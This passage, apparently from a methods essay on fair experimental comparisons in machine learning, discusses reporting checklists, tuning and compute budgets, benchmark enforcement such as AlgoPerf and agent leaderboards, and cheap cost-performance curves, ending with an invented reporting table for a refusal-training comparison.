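Published reversals can't show how often unequal budgets produce a false winner. Researchers tend to re-test results they doubt, and a re-test that overturns a result is easier to publish than one that confirms it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published comparisons would reverse at equal budgets. Researchers re-test 20 that they doubt, find 12 reversals, and publish all 12 but only three of the eight confirmations. The published re-tests would then show reversals in 12 of 15 cases, or 80%, when the true rate is 5%.

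### What the existing rules cover

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reproduces the item on compute. Under this item, authors should state the type of hardware they used, the compute for each run and the estimated total. They should also say whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed or preliminary runs. Another item covers hyperparameters and how the authors chose them.

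These items come close to what a reader needs, but neither requires the number of trials for each method. A team could comply by giving one total for the project, even if nearly all of it went to the team's own method. Authors can also answer "yes" without covering every part of an item. The paper just mentioned justifies its "yes" by pointing to the hardware and GPU hours in an appendix, without mentioning failed or preliminary runs.

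The NeurIPS item on error bars has a similar gap. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) answers it by stating that it used three seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation. The spread between seeds shows how much luck affects results at the chosen settings, but not how many settings the team tried before choosing them. Three seeds are also few. If two methods have three runs each and similar spreads, their averages must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level.

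The robustness checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 is more specific about attacks. Authors should state a threat model, attack their own defence adaptively and report the attack's settings. They should also plot the attack's success rate against its number of steps to check that the rate has levelled off, and confirm that an attack with no limit on perturbation size always succeeds. The last check would have exposed the defence with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on images that an attacker could turn completely grey. However, the ensemble defence whose accuracy levelled off at 10% would have passed the plot check, even though a different attack then reduced its accuracy to zero. The checklist also focuses on testing a single defence, so a paper can follow it and still compare defences with very different training budgets.

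For language models, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends reporting separate counts of gradient computations and of calls to the target model, the model that writes the prompts and the judge. Papers should also give the stopping rule and the number of separate searches. None of these counts includes the hours that people spent designing the attack. If an attack gets five responses per request, the baseline should be the unmodified request sent five times. A model that complies with a plain request 10% of the time will comply at least once in five independent attempts 41% of the time, without any attack.

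Dodge and colleagues recommend reporting the number of trials, the search ranges, the selection rule, and a curve of expected best score against number of trials. The curve shows what a smaller search would probably have found, but it can't account for what a team had already learned from experience about where to search. They acknowledge that there may be no way to correct for this, and that even equal numbers of trials may not be fair. Tu and colleagues want similar curves of accuracy against attempts. They also found that papers often omit the exact versions of the prompts and datasets, which others need to repeat the test properly.

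Research on agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) has focused on monetary cost. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) found that simple strategies, such as retrying after a failed test, were about as accurate as elaborate programming agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. They recommend plotting accuracy against cost in dollars and publishing token counts, so that readers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Such a plot is very helpful for choosing an agent but less helpful for judging the idea behind it, because a provider's price cut can change the ranking.

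### Do reporting rules change behaviour?

The best evidence comes from four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021, which required authors to complete a checklist based on the one by Dodge and colleagues. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses. Based on the answers for accepted papers, reporting had risen on eight of the ten items that could be compared with the 50 papers from 2018.

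The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because Dodge and colleagues checked the 2018 papers by hand, while the later figures come from authors' own answers. Magnusson and colleagues cite NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of authors said they had supplied code but reviewers could confirm this for only 27.7%. Some authors may not have taken the checklist seriously. About 8% of submissions had the same answer to every question, and those with "yes" throughout had a lower acceptance rate than average. There was also no comparison with conferences that had no checklist, so reporting might have improved anyway.

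On the item most relevant to tuning, fewer than half of the submissions claimed to give the number of trials, and one of the four conferences left the question out. Answers barely changed from one conference to the next, so reporting seems to have stalled after the initial rise, though one year is a short time to see a trend. The conferences required authors to answer the questions but not to include the information in their papers.

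Later evidence also suggests that rules help a little. Hao and colleagues found that compute reporting rates tend to be higher at conferences that require it, although these conferences may differ in other ways. Reviewers have mixed views of checklists. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that 34% of reviewers at NeurIPS 2019 said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission. At two of the language-processing conferences, 77% found them at least somewhat useful. Magnusson and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklists with the papers, which would let readers catch false answers.

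All of this evidence concerns what authors report. None of it shows that they began to give competing methods more equal budgets.

### Disclosure and enforcement

When a paper reports its budgets, readers can detect unequal ones. Meng and colleagues published their search ranges, so readers can see that SimPO had 48 combinations of settings and DPO had 12, but they can't tell how DPO would have done with 48. A shared benchmark can prevent unequal budgets by enforcing the same limit for everyone.

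Logs of actual running times made it possible to correct part of a budget error in tests of the AutoML system Orcetra without running anything again. According to *Winning by Peeking*, Orcetra overran its 60-second limit on 78% of datasets and took more than twice the limit on half. Its share of wins fell from 57.1% to 49.4% when the comparison was limited to datasets where it took no longer than its rival FLAML, and to 44.4% when limited to those where it took no longer than either rival. These datasets may not be typical, since Orcetra probably kept to its limit more often on small ones. The corrected experiment, which also changed how Orcetra chose its models, gave a still lower share of 34.3%.

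Even when a time limit is enforced, the budgets are equal only if each system has the same computing power available. The authors had also repeated part of the original comparison when their computer was busier. Orcetra's scores stayed the same on 117 of 131 datasets, but its rivals did worse because they got less done in the same number of seconds. Adding these results to the original ones would have raised Orcetra's share of wins to 61.2%. The main public benchmark for such systems, the OpenML AutoML Benchmark, avoids most of these problems. It stops each system from outside when time runs out, keeps the test data hidden during the search and reports the time each system took.

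AlgoPerf, an optimizer benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), also enforces a tuning budget. It measures how long each optimizer takes to reach a target score on identical hardware. In one division of its first competition, entrants submitted a single set of search ranges for all tasks. The organisers drew five settings from those ranges, kept the fastest result, repeated this five times and used the median. In the other division, optimizers had to run without outside tuning, and any tuning they did themselves counted towards their time. Distributed Shampoo, which won the first division, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The optimizers that did best in the study by Wen and colleagues do the same, so careful tuning led to similar conclusions in both cases.

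AlgoPerf's rules solve the problem of carelessly tuned baselines, but they don't equalize the work entrants do beforehand to find good hyperparameter ranges. The organizers reduce the advantage of doing more of this work by adding task variations that entrants haven't seen.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) is a compromise between disclosure and enforcement. Its organisers ran the agents themselves, 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks, and recorded the cost of each run, so readers don't have to rely on developers' figures. They did not make all agents spend the same amount. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons, which is another reason to report the whole curve of accuracy against budget instead of only the result at the largest budget.

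A benchmark equalizes only the budgets it controls. RobustBench, for example, fixes the attack but not model size or training data. Leaderboards with a fixed test set can also hide tuning. Dodge and colleagues mention later work on the language model BERT that took the best of 20 or 100 random starts to get comparable test scores, a budget the leaderboard didn't show. A benchmark can enforce limits on anything a computer can count, such as seconds, trials or target calls. It is much harder to enforce a limit on the effort spent adapting an attack to a defence, so papers should at least describe who attacked each defence, how long they spent and what they tried.

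### What small groups can afford

A full sweep of budgets is beyond most research groups. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the median accepted paper used four GPUs, and the median project in their survey took 123 days. If one training run takes six hours on four GPUs, comparing two methods with 12 trials each, plus three final runs of each method's best configuration, takes 30 runs, or about a week. With 48 trials per method for every combination of four models and three datasets, the comparison takes 1,224 runs, or 306 days. Requiring comparisons of this size would leave them to the richest groups. Chen and colleagues found that a fifth of the papers accounted for 84% to 90% of the reported GPU capacity each year from 2020 to 2023.

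Fortunately, several cost-performance curves need no extra runs:

- For an attack, researchers can run it once at the largest budget and record the call at which it first succeeds on each request. This gives the success rate at every smaller budget, provided the attack doesn't change its strategy according to the limit.
- For best-of-N, they can draw the largest number of answers once and calculate the results for smaller values of N from subsets.
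- For preference training, they can test saved copies of the model from different stages of a run, which gives points on the curve of reward against KL divergence.
- For tuning, the trials already run are enough to estimate the expected best score for any smaller number of trials.

Curves for training compute and L0 usually take more computation to produce, because most points need a separate training run. A small research group can match the methods at one or two budgets and limit its claim to those budgets.

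A group with few trials can also use most of them on the baseline. If it can run 40, it might give 30 to the baseline and 10 to its new method. A win for the new method would then be more convincing than a win with 20 trials each, because extra tuning couldn't explain it. But if the new method lost, nobody would know whether 10 more trials would have helped.

Publishing the settings and score of every trial takes almost no extra work and lets other people do these calculations. Small groups can also use shared benchmarks, where the organisers pay for the runs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each, but few small groups could have paid for them all.

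### A short reporting table

Most of what a reader needs fits into one table. In this invented example, a team proposes a new way to train an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests and compares it with DPO. The new method also trains on simulated attacks, so it processes 80 million tokens per run, while DPO processes 20 million. Both methods use eight FLOPs per parameter per token.

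| | New method | DPO baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning trials | 24 | 4 |
| Search ranges | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, β 0.01 to 0.5 | Learning rate 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, β fixed at 0.1 |
| Training FLOPs, one run | 5.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Training FLOPs, all runs | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Cost per 500-token answer | 8 trillion FLOPs | 8 trillion FLOPs |
| Attack budget | PAIR, 100 target calls per request, not adapted | PAIR, 100 target calls per request, not adapted |
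| Selection rule | Lowest ASR on 100 validation requests | Lowest ASR on 100 validation requests |
| Seeds for the final result | 3 | 3 |
| ASR on the test requests | 18% | 30% |

In a comparison of SAEs, L0 and the number of features would replace the attack budget.

The table shows that the team matched the cost per answer, the target calls and the selection rule. It did not match the tuning or the training compute, and the new method used about 17 times as many training FLOPs in total. Suppose the team also publishes the scores of its 24 trials, and they show that the expected best ASR from four trials is 23%. If both methods had four trials, the new method's lead would be about 7 points instead of 12.

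Some of those 7 points could still come from other differences. The baseline's highest learning rate was a tenth of the new method's, and Mahadik and colleagues found that DPO worked best on one dataset at 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is outside the baseline's range. Nobody adapted the attack to either model, so the true ASR of both could be much higher, and an attack designed for the new method might eliminate its lead.

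The table also helps readers decide which experiment to run next. Training DPO once on 80 million tokens would show whether the baseline benefits from the extra training compute, and it would take about 4% of the FLOPs the team has already used on its own method.
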